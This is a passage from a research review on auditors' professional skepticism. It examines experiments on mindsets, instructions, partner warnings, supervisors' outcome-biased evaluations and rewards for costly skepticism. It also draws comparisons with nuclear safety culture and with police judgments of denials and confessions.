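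In the first experiment, 26 auditors averaging almost ten years' experience then considered a large debt that was six months overdue. The customer had confirmed the amount, and the client's credit manager blamed the delay on the customer's inadequate accounting system. Auditors who had rated the statements put the chance of collecting the full amount at 51% on average, compared with 68% for those who had sorted them. The researchers counted the lower figure as more skeptical.

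The result was statistically significant because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-tailed test (p = 0.034). Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 35 percentage points for the difference, so the effect could be large or absent.

The lower estimate is also not clearly better. Auditors read in the case that this company had collected about half of its debts that were six months overdue. The more skeptical group's estimate was almost exactly that rate, as if they had given the credit manager's explanation no weight. That could be sensible, since the customer had been taking longer and longer to pay. But if the accounting system had caused the delay, the less skeptical group was closer to the truth. To find out which group was better calibrated, researchers would need many such debts and a record of how many customers paid.

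In the second experiment, a new group of 35 auditors saw an analysis of a company's inventory values based on Benford's law. In many large sets of genuine figures, about 30% begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. A marked departure from this pattern can be a sign of error or manipulation, and the inventory values clearly did not fit it. This time the auditors who had sorted the statements were more skeptical, rating the likelihood of a material misstatement at 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.38 for the others. The difference was only marginally significant, even in a one-tailed test (p = 0.074).

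The groups did not differ in how much they would change the hours budgeted for testing inventory, so any extra doubt had no visible effect on the work they planned. No participant saw inventory values that fitted Benford's law, so the experiment does not show whether the extra doubt was selective.

### Whether the results conflict

The experiments appear to conflict on whether auditors should think abstractly or concretely, and so do other studies. According to Fehrenbacher and colleagues, *Auditing Complex Estimates* (Backof, Carpenter and Thayer, 2018) found more skepticism among auditors who had considered the concrete question of how management arrived at a specific assumption. An earlier experiment by Backof and colleagues (2016) found more skepticism when auditors considered the abstract question of why the company should use an accounting method it did not want.

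| Experiment | Thinking that went with more skepticism | What the auditors evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Rasso | Abstract | A complex estimate, from broad and incomplete evidence |
| Backof and colleagues, 2016 | Abstract | A choice between accounting methods |
| Backof and colleagues, 2018 | Concrete | A complete set of management's assumptions |
| Fehrenbacher and colleagues, first experiment | Concrete | One overdue debt, with nearly complete evidence |
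| Fehrenbacher and colleagues, second experiment | Abstract | A preliminary analysis of inventory |

Fehrenbacher and colleagues attribute the differences between these results to the kind of evidence auditors had. When auditors have a narrow and fairly complete set of facts, they do best to examine the details. When the evidence is broad and incomplete, they need to consider several explanations and hold off judgment, which abstract thinking makes easier. This explanation is plausible and fits all five rows. It also fits Griffith and colleagues' finding that auditors improved by connecting facts from different parts of the audit.

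The weakness is that the tasks differ in many other ways, including how the researchers measured skepticism. A more ordinary explanation fits Fehrenbacher and colleagues' data nearly as well.

| Question | Average after sorting statements | Average after rating statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of collecting the debt in full (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood that inventory is misstated (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 3.38 |
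| Likelihood of misstatement due to fraud (1 to 7) | 3.43 | 3.10 |
| Likelihood of misstatement due to error (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 3.71 |

The auditors who sorted statements gave higher numbers on all four questions. A high number meant trust in the first experiment and doubt in the second, so the apparent reversal could simply reflect a tendency in each group to choose higher or lower numbers. The rating group had just answered 40 questions on a five-point scale, which may have affected how they used the next scale. The groups' similar answers about audit hours are some evidence against this explanation. The pattern could also be due to chance, because there were so few participants. Fehrenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the first tasks differed in ways other than mindset, and that these differences may have produced the results. They also could not verify that sorting had made anyone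 think abstractly.

The higher numbers are also the opposite of what psychologists have found. *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* reports studies in which people who were thinking abstractly judged events to be less probable, even when the task that induced the abstract thinking was unrelated to those events. In *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood*, Lermer and colleagues (2016) found that people thinking concretely gave higher risk estimates for several adverse events.

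A general rise or fall in risk estimates can make people more accurate without making them better at telling one case from another. Thinking concretely may correct auditors who put a 40% risk at 30%, but it will make those who put a 2% risk at 10% less accurate. Lermer and colleagues suggest that professional risk managers could improve their estimates of common events by thinking concretely, but abstract thinking did not make them more accurate about extremely unlikely events. Material misstatements are rare in most accounts, so a prompt that raises every estimate does not help an auditor who overestimates small risks.

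Explanations based on how well a mindset fits the task also need to be tested with predictions made in advance, because a researcher can usually find some kind of fit afterwards. Hong (2019), in *How Does “Fit” Versus “Non-fit” Affect Audits of Estimates?*, predicted that auditors would judge estimates better when their way of thinking (abstract or concrete) fit their focus (preventing bad outcomes or achieving good ones). The opposite happened, and Hong then developed a new prediction to account for it.

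The results on deliberation are easier to reconcile with the rest, because deliberation concerns whether the auditor still regards the question as open, and an auditor could deliberate in great detail about a single overdue debt. To settle the disagreement over abstraction, researchers would need one experiment that randomly assigns auditors to abstract or concrete thinking and to narrow or broad evidence, and that includes both sound and misstated accounts.

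### Asking for evidence on both sides

Some instructions specify what auditors should look for. IFAC describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2015) in which auditors received guidance to obtain evidence to "support", to "oppose", or to "support and oppose" management's claim about a fair value. Auditors who had to do both were more skeptical, in the sense that they arrived at a lower value.

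A lower value is better only up to a point. If an asset is worth $40 million and the company claims $45 million, an auditor who settles on $42 million is closer to the truth than the company, but one who settles on $35 million is just as far off. The experiment shows that wording affects the estimate, but a lower estimate alone doesn't show that auditors became more accurate.

*Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* examined the effect of instructing auditors to focus on documenting evidence both for and against their preliminary conclusion. These auditors were less dismissive of facts that contradicted management's estimate than auditors who focused only on supporting evidence. The instruction changed how they interpreted the contradicting evidence as well as what they documented.

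This instruction has a good chance of improving discrimination, because what the auditor finds depends on whether the estimate is sound. If the 8% growth forecast is sound, a search for contrary evidence should turn up little, and the auditor can accept the forecast with better reason than before. However, the search takes time, and an auditor who has to fill a box labeled "contradicting evidence" may put trivial objections in it.

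In a study by Parlee and colleagues (2015), also described by IFAC, auditors read a story with a metaphor about the potential deceit of people who provide information, and were more skeptical in the audit task that followed. The story contained no facts about the client, so the auditors could not learn from it whether the manager was lying, but it might have made them read more closely. Brewster, Peecher and Solomon warned in the title of a paper on the 2016 midyear program of the American Accounting Association (2016) that "Prompts to Be Skeptical Can Hurt", and named auditor wisdom as what helps in assessing the risk of intentional misstatement.

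### What a partner says

A prompt can carry more weight when it comes from the partner in charge of an audit than from a form, since the partner also judges the team's work. Carpenter and Reimers (2013), in *Professional Skepticism*, varied how strongly a partner emphasized skepticism and how many signs of fraud the case contained. Strong emphasis led audit managers to identify relevant fraud risk factors and choose relevant audit procedures more effectively and efficiently.

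The efficiency finding suggests that the managers were selective rather than listing everything they could think of. For example, a manager might name ten risk factors without the partner's encouragement, six of them relevant. If she names eight relevant factors and two irrelevant ones with encouragement, she has become more selective. If she names eight of each, she has found the two extra relevant factors by listing more factors overall. Varying the level of fraud indicators also tested whether the partner's emphasis mattered more when there was more to find. But a case with few indicators may still involve fraud, and a manager who lists relevant risk factors may still reach the wrong conclusion about the accounts.

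A partner's manner may also affect skepticism. In one experiment, auditors who were strongly aware of being part of the team were more skeptical when the partner's style was supportive than when it was not. A partner's emphasis on skepticism would probably have less effect if the partner gets irritated by questions.

Telling staff that fraud is likely, unlike telling them to be skeptical, makes a claim about the client that can be wrong. Suppose that 4 of a partner's 100 clients have committed fraud, and she warns the teams on 10 clients, including 3 of those 4. The chance of fraud is then 30% for a team that was warned and about 1% for one that wasn't, so both should adjust how much evidence they need. If she instead warns all 100 teams, the chance of fraud after a warning is still 4%, and teams that respond to it will mostly raise more false alarms.

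Harding and Trotman (2017), in *The effect of partner communications of fraud likelihood and skeptical orientation*, studied partners' statements about the likelihood of fraud together with the direction of the auditor's skepticism. That skepticism can be directed inward, at the auditor's own judgments, or outward, at other people and the evidence they provide. A warning about fraud encourages outward skepticism. An auditor who also looks inward might ask whether the partner's warning has made her see an ordinary late payment as a sign of fraud, which could help reduce false alarms.

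Expecting a low risk of fraud can also make auditors less skeptical, as it did in the 2005 experiment described earlier. Payne and Ramsay measured skepticism in that experiment by how truthful auditors thought the client was. Their paper, *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, also reports that junior staff were more skeptical than seniors, and that seniors who expected a moderate or high risk were no more skeptical than seniors with no information.

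The seniors may have trusted their own reading of the client over the warning, or they may have learned from experience to discount warnings in general. Ratings of truthfulness can't show whether they were right to ignore the warning, because judging that would take a study with both honest and dishonest clients.

A low assessment of fraud risk may also prevent later prompts from working. IFAC describes an experiment by Brazel and colleagues (2014) in which auditors were generally insensitive to a red flag for fraud. A prompt to help them identify it worked only when the initial assessment of fraud risk was high, not medium or low. If this also happens in real audits, prompts will help least when a team has wrongly judged its client to be low-risk during planning.

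## Whether rewards and penalties raise skepticism

An auditor who notices a red flag still has to decide whether to investigate it. Investigating may take her over budget and annoy the client, and her supervisor will then write an evaluation that affects her pay and promotion. A firm could therefore try to raise skepticism by changing what supervisors reward, without teaching auditors anything new about fraud.

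The difficulty is choosing what to reward. If a firm rewards auditors only for finding misstatements, they get no credit for a warranted inquiry that finds none, but if it rewards every inquiry, they can earn credit by questioning sound accounts.

### The outcome effect

Supervisors seem to reward results. Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart (2016) asked 96 audit seniors at one international firm to evaluate Sam, a fictional junior auditor who was checking the revenue of a company's sporting goods division. Revenue had risen while staff numbers and production space had fallen. Sam investigated, went well over budget and learned that the division had outsourced some work overseas. Some seniors then read that the accounts were right, and others read that the overseas operation had been recording revenue too early. Sam had the same evidence and took the same steps in both versions, but the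 seniors rated Sam higher when there was a misstatement, a pattern researchers call the outcome effect.

Brazel, Maksymov and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the experiment with 89 seniors from two large firms. They had written eight evaluations on average, compared with three in the original study. The scale for rating Sam ran from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations).

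| Study and condition | Sam found no misstatement | Sam found a misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Sam kept the senior informed | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019, no explanation in the budget file | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| 2019, explanation in the budget file | 1.67 | 3.35 |

The average gap in 2019 was 1.61 points, or nearly one standard deviation, and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.3. The seniors evidently still had the habit despite their practice at evaluating staff. Brazel and colleagues say they have replicated the effect in three studies. The same team discovered the effect, and the published replication reuses the original case, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in other kinds of audit work.

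The researchers say that supervisors "penalize" skepticism that finds nothing. They mean that the unlucky Sam scored lower than if the same work had found something, though still above 0. According to the preprint *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, firms combine each auditor's evaluations into a yearly one and rank auditors against others with the same experience. They use the ranking to decide on raises, bonuses, promotions and client assignments, so a small difference in ratings can have large consequences.

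Brazel and colleagues also asked the seniors how they saw the time Sam had spent. Those who read that the accounts were right saw less benefit in it and were more inclined to call it "lost time" than a "normal cost" of the audit. Seniors who saw it as lost time rated Sam lower. They seem to have judged Sam as if he could have known the answer from the start.

Judging people by results can be reasonable when a supervisor has little other information, because over many audits, an auditor who is good at recognizing what warrants an inquiry will find more misstatements per inquiry than one who questions things at random. But the seniors in these experiments knew what Sam had seen and done, so the result of a single inquiry added very little information.

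In the 2016 study, the effect persisted even when Sam consulted the senior extensively, and when the company's audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit) gave the auditors more support. Schaefer and Brazel add in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that evaluators still marked juniors down for inquiries that found nothing, even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves.

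The 2019 experiment also tested whether documentation would narrow the gap in evaluations. Half of the seniors saw a note in the budget file that described the mismatch between revenue and the other figures, cited the relevant auditing standards and listed the additional procedures. The note did not narrow the gap, which was 1.54 points without it and 1.68 with it. Among seniors who read that Sam had found nothing, those who saw the note were somewhat more likely to call the overrun a normal cost (p = 0.058, one-tailed), but they did not rate Sam any higher. Seventeen of the 89 seniors misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, but excluding those who failed either this or the other memory check did not change the conclusions.

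All of these remedies gave the senior more information or more reason to be sympathetic, but the senior still made the evaluation after learning the result. A firm could instead have the senior rate the decision to investigate when approving it, before anyone knows what the inquiry will find.

### What the ratings encourage auditors to do

The 2019 ratings allow a rough calculation of what an ambitious auditor should do. If p is the chance that a red flag reflects a misstatement, an auditor who investigates can expect an average rating of:

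1.65 + 1.61p

Brazel and colleagues did not measure how seniors would rate someone who ignored the red flag and finished on budget. If that person would get 2.0, investigating leads to a better expected rating only when p is above about 22%.

Investors would want a much lower threshold. If a missed misstatement costs them as much as 50 needless inquiries, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misstatement is above about 2%. An auditor who cared only about evaluations would ignore every red flag that put the chance between 2% and 22%. That range could include many red flags, because material misstatements are rare. Real auditors also worry about missing a fraud and take some pride in their work, so their threshold is probably lower than 22%. But the calculation shows how supervisors can discourage warranted inquiries even when they rate each one positively.

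Raising the rating for an inquiry that finds nothing would remove this problem but encourage unwarranted inquiries. If Sam got 3.26 whatever the result, investigating would score above the assumed 2.0 even when there was no red flag. The firm would get more true alarms but also more false ones. To avoid this, the reward has to depend on whether the evidence justified the inquiry, which is harder to judge than whether the inquiry found anything. Auditors could also be paid for accuracy, as in incentive schemes for environmental auditors, but someone would have to check their work independently.

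### When a reward backfires

In 2022, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer published three experiments on what happens when a supervisor does reward costly skepticism. The preprint describes the first in detail, which is the experiment with 112 audit seniors mentioned at the start of the report.

Participants imagined that they were in their first year on a company's audit and had never worked with the audit's manager. In the scenario, they had noticed changes in how long the company expected some of its assets to last, which affects the depreciation it records. They had done extra tests, found no misstatement, caused friction with the client and gone over budget. The manager rated this work "exceeded expectations" for half of the participants and "met expectations" for the others. The researchers counted only the first rating as a reward.

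Next, the participants examined the 9% growth in sales. Industry data and other financial figures supported it, but the nonfinancial measures, such as customer numbers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. Participants read that more testing would probably exceed the budget and that the client would react badly to unwarranted tests. They then decided whether the sales figure needed more work.

NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, a press release from the lead researcher's university, says that rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags. In the preprint, however, 47% of rewarded auditors called for more work, compared with 53% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with rewards lowering that share by up to about 24 percentage points or raising it by up to about 13.

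The preprint's case for a harmful effect depends on how auditors responded to more severe red flags, and on a statistical model of why they held back.

| Response | 1% fall | 21% fall | 41% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived inconsistency with sales (1 to 10), no reward | 4.44 | 6.53 | 7.90 |
| Perceived inconsistency with sales (1 to 10), rewarded | 5.75 | 7.74 | 7.22 |
| Called for more work, no reward | 35% | 50% | 70% |
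| Called for more work, rewarded | 45% | 53% | 44% |
| Would raise the fall with the manager, no reward | 31% | 36% | 79% |
| Would raise the fall with the manager, rewarded | 44% | 50% | 53% |

Without a reward, auditors were twice as likely to call for more work after the largest fall as after the smallest. With a reward, the size of the fall made almost no difference, and the inconsistency auditors perceived no longer predicted whether they called for more work (the correlation was −0.06, compared with 0.37 without a reward).

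The rewarded auditors called for slightly more work than the unrewarded auditors after the smallest fall and much less after the largest. If the reward had only raised their threshold for evidence, they would have called for less work at every level. If the 41% fall counts as a flawed item and the 1% fall as a sound one, d′ was about 0.9 without a reward and about zero with one. This is only an analogy, because the case never established whether the sales figure was wrong. If the pattern is real, the reward made auditors' actions less sensitive to the evidence but left their perception of it largely intact.

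The response to severity was 36 percentage points weaker with a reward, but this difference may be due to chance. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 or fewer people, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 80 points. A larger study would be needed to establish that rewarded auditors stop responding to more serious signs of trouble.

The fall in auditors' willingness to tell the manager is the hardest to explain as a sensible way to protect the budget, because they could mention the problem and let the manager decide what to do. Perhaps they expected the manager to assign them the extra work.

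### Quitting while ahead

Brazel and colleagues explain the effect with prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people who see themselves as ahead tend to avoid gambles in which they could lose what they have gained.

Suppose a senior auditor goes over budget on depreciation, finds nothing and expects a middling evaluation. Her manager instead gives her "exceeded expectations", which she thinks will put her near the top of her class of seniors. Rewarded auditors estimated that consistently getting the evaluation they received would rank them 8.65 on average on a ten-point scale, while unrewarded auditors estimated 4.90.

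An auditor who has been rewarded for skepticism does not expect to be rewarded again, because she knows that supervisors seldom reward it. Rewarded auditors predicted that the manager would rate their sales work lower than they rated it themselves. So she is in a good position and has little hope of improving it by being skeptical again.

Investigating sales is now a gamble for the auditor. She will probably spend hours on it, lose goodwill and find nothing, which could mean a worse evaluation. Accepting the figure feels safer because few accounts are materially misstated. She can usually think of an innocent explanation for the fall in customers, so she doesn't feel that she has neglected her duty. Brazel and colleagues call this a "quit while you're ahead" mentality.

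They supported this account with a model that estimated how much of the reward's effect came from changing auditors' beliefs about their rank. Auditors who thought their evaluation put them higher were less likely to call for more work, after accounting for the reward itself and their stated motivation to be skeptical. The model suggests that 75% of rewarded auditors would have called for more work if the reward hadn't changed those beliefs, compared with the 47% who did. The researchers had also expected the reward to raise motivation, but motivation barely rose, from 7.43 to 7.56 out of 10.

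The 75% is a projection, since no experiment gave auditors the reward without their feeling ahead. The researchers randomly assigned the evaluations, but not the auditors' beliefs about their rank. An auditor who expects to rank highly may simply be more confident in her reading of the figures and see less need for further tests. The published version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes the mechanism in terms of risk aversion, which is closer to the theory than beliefs about rank are.

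The comparison group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members had gone over budget for a good reason as well, but the manager had told them only that they met expectations. If that disappointed them, they may have become more willing to take a risk or more eager to prove themselves. The unrewarded auditors expected the manager to rate their next piece of work somewhat higher than they rated it themselves (p = 0.07). Because the experiment had no group without an evaluation, it can't show whether the reward lowered skepticism or the middling evaluation raised it.

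### Students and supportive supervisors

The second experiment used a similar case with 36 practicing auditors and 52 accounting graduate students to test whether auditors learn to be surprised by such rewards. According to NC State, the auditors reacted as those in the first experiment had, but rewarded students became more likely to follow up red flags. The students were not surprised that a manager would reward costly skepticism. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job to avoid further risk once they have been rewarded.

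That interpretation is reasonable, but students and auditors differ in other ways besides what they expect from managers. Students have never had to explain an overrun to a real manager, so the warning about the budget may have meant less to them. They are also used to taking a teacher's approval as a sign to do more of the same. With only 36 auditors divided between the conditions, the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly auditors react.

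The 71 participants in the third experiment were undergraduate or graduate accounting students. The researchers told half of them that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and this led to a larger increase in identifying and investigating red flags. According to the published abstract, the increase was due to lower aversion to risk.

If rewarded auditors avoid further inquiries in order to quit while ahead, consistent support gives them less reason to do so, because they can expect the next warranted inquiry to be rewarded too. However, the experiment tested consistent support on students, and students in the previous experiment had already responded well to a single reward. Practicing auditors may not believe a manager who announces support for costly skepticism if earlier managers have rated them lower for it.

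The seniors in the preprint's first experiment, who were practicing auditors, said whether their own managers would reward skepticism that went over budget, strained relations with the client and found nothing. Among seniors who got only a middling evaluation in the case, those with such managers reported more motivation to be skeptical than the others (8.53 compared with 6.83 out of 10). A history of rewards for skepticism that found nothing was also associated with more calls for further work, but a history of rewards for skepticism in general was not. The seniors described their managers after finishing the case, so some may have given answers that fitted what they had just done.

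Investigating red flags more is probably an improvement where auditors have been ignoring serious ones. These experiments do not show how consistent support affects false alarms, because every version of the first experiment's case contained a red flag of some kind. A supervisor who praises every inquiry could produce the same results as one who praises only warranted inquiries.

Training could help auditors and supervisors learn the difference. The usual training cases contain a misstatement, so trainees get used to their questions uncovering one. Future supervisors take the same courses and may conclude that a good question is one that uncovers a misstatement. Brazel and colleagues suggest training both groups on cases of costly skepticism, so that juniors practice it and supervisors practice rewarding it. A course would also need some cases with no red flags.

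### Rewards, penalties and the inspector's point of view

Some experiments have found that incentives raise skepticism, but the result depends on who gets them and how the researchers measure skepticism. In *The combined effect of perspective-taking and incentives on professional skepticism*, Ho, Phang and Moroney (2021) asked 177 experienced Big 4 auditors to look at an estimate from the point of view of either the company's management or an audit inspector. Each auditor worked under a reward, a penalty or no incentive.

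Without incentives, auditors who took management's perspective were more skeptical about whether the company's fair value estimate was appropriate, while those who took the inspector's perspective saw a greater need for more evidence.

An auditor who imagines being the manager may see where the manager could have chosen a convenient assumption, which bears directly on the estimate. One who imagines an inspector thinks instead about what the file lacks. That could lead to evidence that exposes a bad estimate, or to more documentation for whatever conclusion the auditor has already reached.

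Incentives helped when auditors assessed management's assumptions, where taking the inspector's perspective had only a weak effect. They increased skepticism more for auditors who took the inspector's perspective than for those who took management's, and rewards had a greater effect than penalties. The researchers did not find a similar combined effect on the demand for evidence, but with about 30 auditors in each of the six groups, they could easily have missed a modest one.

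These results don't establish that rewards are generally better than penalties. An auditor might respond to a penalty by asking for so much evidence that nobody can fault her, without thinking harder about the assumptions. The scores also don't show whether the incentives simply made auditors harsher toward every estimate.

Differences between people may explain some of the disagreement among experiments. Ko and colleagues ran two experiments on complex estimates and found that rewards increased skepticism only among auditors with extrinsic motivation, who work largely for outside benefits such as pay and recognition. Rewards had no effect on auditors with more intrinsic motivation, who find the work satisfying in itself. Tangible rewards worked better than intangible ones, but again only for the extrinsically motivated.

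If that holds in practice, a bonus would mostly affect auditors who had been holding back because skepticism went unrewarded, and would have little effect on those who are already as skeptical as they think they should be. But Brazel and colleagues found no overall increase in calls for more work after praise, which is an intangible reward. The praise was for past work, and the manager did not promise to repeat it. A firm that announced in advance how it would evaluate warranted inquiries would be offering a different incentive from a manager who gives unexpected praise.

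Auditors also face pressure from outside the evaluation system. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and colleagues (2015) in which auditors said that inspections and reviews of their work made them more skeptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. Auditors risk a penalty if an inspection finds poor work, but inspections also lead to some of the documentation. The risk of a penalty could therefore make an auditor read a contract more carefully, or make her spend the time documenting why a closer reading was unnecessary.

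Lack of time probably reduces discrimination as well as the willingness to object, because an auditor in a hurry collects less evidence. Schaefer and Brazel summarize research on the 2000s, when American regulators shortened the deadline for companies' annual reports. The quality of reported earnings fell where the change forced auditors to finish earlier. Those companies also had less time to prepare their accounts, so the auditors may not be responsible for all of the decline. In another survey they cite, 40% of auditors said their workload reached a point where their judgment began to suffer. A bonus for skepticism would do little for an auditor who has no time left to investigate.

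### Which supervisors reward skepticism

If consistent support works, a firm needs supervisors who will provide it. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes a study of 127 auditors who evaluate junior staff. They all read about a junior who spotted a genuine red flag, investigated it and found an innocent explanation. They then rated the junior's performance and answered questions about themselves.

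The researchers looked at 19 characteristics and found that three were strongly associated with a higher rating for the junior. One was a tendency to suspend judgment, a dimension of the Hurtt scale. Supervisors also rated the junior higher if their own supervisors had rewarded them for skepticism, or if they had worked in places that encouraged junior and senior auditors to consult one another.

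The study's abstract instead emphasizes whether supervisors believed their own audit partner would view the junior's skepticism favorably. In an earlier analysis in the preprint, also based on 127 supervisors, belief in the partner's approval and experience of consultation both predicted higher ratings, but past rewards for costly skepticism and the total Hurtt score did not. The partner's expected reaction therefore has more consistent support as an explanation than the idea that supervisors pass on the rewards they once received.

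Even in that result, approval of the junior may cause the belief about the partner instead of resulting from it, because a supervisor who thinks the junior did well will naturally expect the partner to agree. To test this, researchers could tell half of a group of supervisors that the partner supports costly skepticism and compare their ratings with the other half's.

The finding about suspension of judgment needs to be replicated before a firm uses it to choose supervisors. With 19 characteristics tested at the usual 5% significance level, about one would be expected to pass by chance. In the factor analyses in Qatar and Malaysia, the items on suspension of judgment also did not form a separate dimension. Still, the association is plausible, because someone who waits for evidence before concluding should be less surprised when a red flag turns out to be innocent.

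After learning that the junior's inquiry had found nothing, the supervisors in the preprint's analysis also rated the junior's skepticism on a scale where 0 meant appropriately skeptical and +5 meant overly skeptical. The average was 1.05, so most of them presumably thought the inquiry was about right or slightly excessive. Since nobody read a version in which the junior found a misstatement, the study can't show whether they would have called the same inquiry excessive if it had found one.

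### Firm culture in the UK

British auditors describe similar problems with rewards, although their accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments. For the FRC's *Audit Firm Culture Report*, the research agency BritainThinks held 21 focus groups with 120 auditors and interviewed 21 partners, divided evenly among seven large firms. Participants said that firms were inconsistent in linking skepticism to pay, promotion and feedback. Managers and junior auditors in particular were unclear how good work led to rewards at their level. They also said that time pressure discouraged them from challenging a company's management, for fear of causing delays.

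The agency randomly selected the auditors below partner level from staff lists, which is better than letting firms nominate them. But it chose the partners because they had done good audits, so it could not compare them with partners whose audits had gone wrong. The auditors spoke in front of colleagues from their own firm, so some may have been reluctant to criticize it. The FRC calls such research indicative rather than representative. More importantly, nobody measured whether auditors at firms with clearer rewards caught more misstatements or raised fewer false alarms.

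The FRC also reports that ineffective challenge of management was a key factor in more than 80% of the audits it judged to need more than minor improvements. Without a similar count for good audits, this figure can't show how strongly ineffective challenge is associated with poor quality. It also doesn't show whether rewards were the cause.

One of the report's proposals is to give more recognition, backed by firm-wide rewards, to auditors who consistently get strong feedback on their skepticism. That feedback would presumably come from the same kind of supervisors who gave Sam a lower rating for finding nothing. Unless supervisors give it before learning the result of an inquiry, the firm will tend to recognize auditors whose questions happened to uncover a misstatement and pass over others who asked equally good questions.

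## Training and feedback for inspectors and investigators

Researchers can seldom check auditors' judgments against the truth, because nobody knows for certain which real accounts are misstated. But when they ask detectives to judge suspects or airport staff to search bags, they can know who lied and which bags held a knife. Studies of these jobs therefore report both missed problems and false alarms more often than studies of auditors do, and can show whether training helped people tell problem cases from harmless ones or only made them more or less suspicious.

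### The questioning attitude in nuclear safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other users of nuclear material, has its own version of professional skepticism, a "questioning attitude". The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists it among the traits of a good safety culture. People who have it "avoid complacency and continually challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to error or inappropriate action. The NRC expects this of everyone who performs or oversees regulated work, including both technicians and inspectors.

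Auditors have a duty to assess claims that someone else has made, so the standards have to specify what auditors may assume about management's honesty. The NRC's definition is about questioning a condition or activity, which may be the worker's own. The stated danger is complacency, and the definition does not mention honesty or deception.

Auditors must also assess evidence critically, but they can stop when it is persuasive. The NRC asks people to keep challenging, and its wording includes no stopping point. Read literally, that wording sets a very low threshold for raising a challenge. This may suit a control room, where a needless check can take two minutes and a missed fault can be catastrophic. But it doesn't help people tell a real discrepancy from a harmless one.

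The NRC (2011) linked the lack of a questioning attitude to lapses in plant security, most visibly guards sleeping in a "ready room" during their shift. It also listed poor oversight, complacency, barriers to raising concerns and inadequate training, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of a questioning attitude contributed. In a leaflet explaining this trait, the NRC notes that it and the related traits were not developed for use in inspections. They describe how people should behave, and the NRC's definition includes no way to measure how well someone's questions identify real faults.

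### Detectives judging denials

Police often decide from a short interview whether a suspect is lying, and then begin an interrogation that presumes guilt. Training courses teach them signs of deception to look for.

In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong tested whether people judge denials more accurately after learning the verbal and nonverbal cues used in the Reid technique, a popular American method of interrogation. Sixteen people committed either a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or a related but innocent act, and all of them denied wrongdoing when questioned. Forty observers, some of whom had been trained in the cues, watched videotapes of the questioning. The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments.

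In *He's Guilty!* (2002), Meissner and Kassin compared 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 untrained students and 20 students trained as in the earlier experiment. Each participant watched videotaped denials by eight suspects, four of them guilty. The investigators knew that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying, so they had no reason to think nearly all were.

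Meissner and Kassin found that neither training nor experience affected how well people distinguished lies from truth, but both appeared to make people more likely to answer that a suspect was lying. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Suppose an untrained observer disbelieves 60% of guilty suspects and 50% of innocent ones, while a detective disbelieves 70% and 60%. The detective catches more liars, and colleagues who hear only about the liars will think him perceptive, but his d′, which measures the ability to tell the two groups apart, is about 0.25, the same as the untrained observer's.

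This is the clearest case so far of an intervention that increases objections without improving judgment. But there is little evidence about training itself. When Meissner and Kassin pooled earlier work, they had only two studies of training and four of experience.

### When suspicion makes people believe a confession

A detective who disbelieves denials might distrust everything suspects say or just expect them to be guilty. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) separated these possibilities in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* by using confessions, where believing the person means judging them guilty.

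The researchers recruited prison inmates in Massachusetts. Each inmate gave a true confession to the crime that had put him in prison and a false confession to another inmate's crime, which he made up from a one- or two-sentence description of that crime. The order of the two confessions varied among inmates. The researchers chose ten of the confessions, five true and five false, and randomly assigned 61 students and 57 investigators to watch them on video or listen to them on audiotape. In a second experiment, 21 other students and 20 other investigators watched the same videos after learning that exactly half of the confessions were false.

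| Group | Believed true confessions | Believed false confessions | Correct judgments | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, video | 56% | 50% | 53% | 6.2 |
| Students, audio | 70% | 42% | 64% | 6.3 |
| Investigators, video | 58% | 74% | 42% | 7.7 |
| Investigators, audio | 70% | 61% | 55% | 7.1 |
| Students told that half were false, video | 53% | 46% | 54% | 5.7 |
| Investigators told that half were false, video | 50% | 53% | 49% | 7.0 |

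The investigators believed about as many true confessions as the students did but far more false ones, because they presumed guilt. An auditor who presumes fraud could make the same mistake. If a bookkeeper says the controller ordered her to backdate invoices, an auditor who already suspects the controller may not ask whether the bookkeeper is covering up her own theft.

Of the 57 investigators, 33 had received special training in interviewing or detecting deception. They were no better than their colleagues at recognizing true confessions, but they believed more of the false ones. Investigators with more years on the job were also worse at telling true confessions from false ones. These are correlations, so training and experience may not have caused the poorer judgments. The investigators may also have expected nearly all the confessions to be true, as most confessions made in a police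 station probably are.

The second experiment tested that explanation. Investigators who knew the proportion of false confessions judged about half of the confessions true, down from 65%, and no longer showed a bias toward guilt. They accepted fewer false confessions, but also somewhat fewer true ones, so their accuracy was still no better than guessing. They also remained more confident than their results justified. Telling reviewers the real rate of error is worth doing because it can correct their threshold, but it doesn't give them a new way to tell one case from another.

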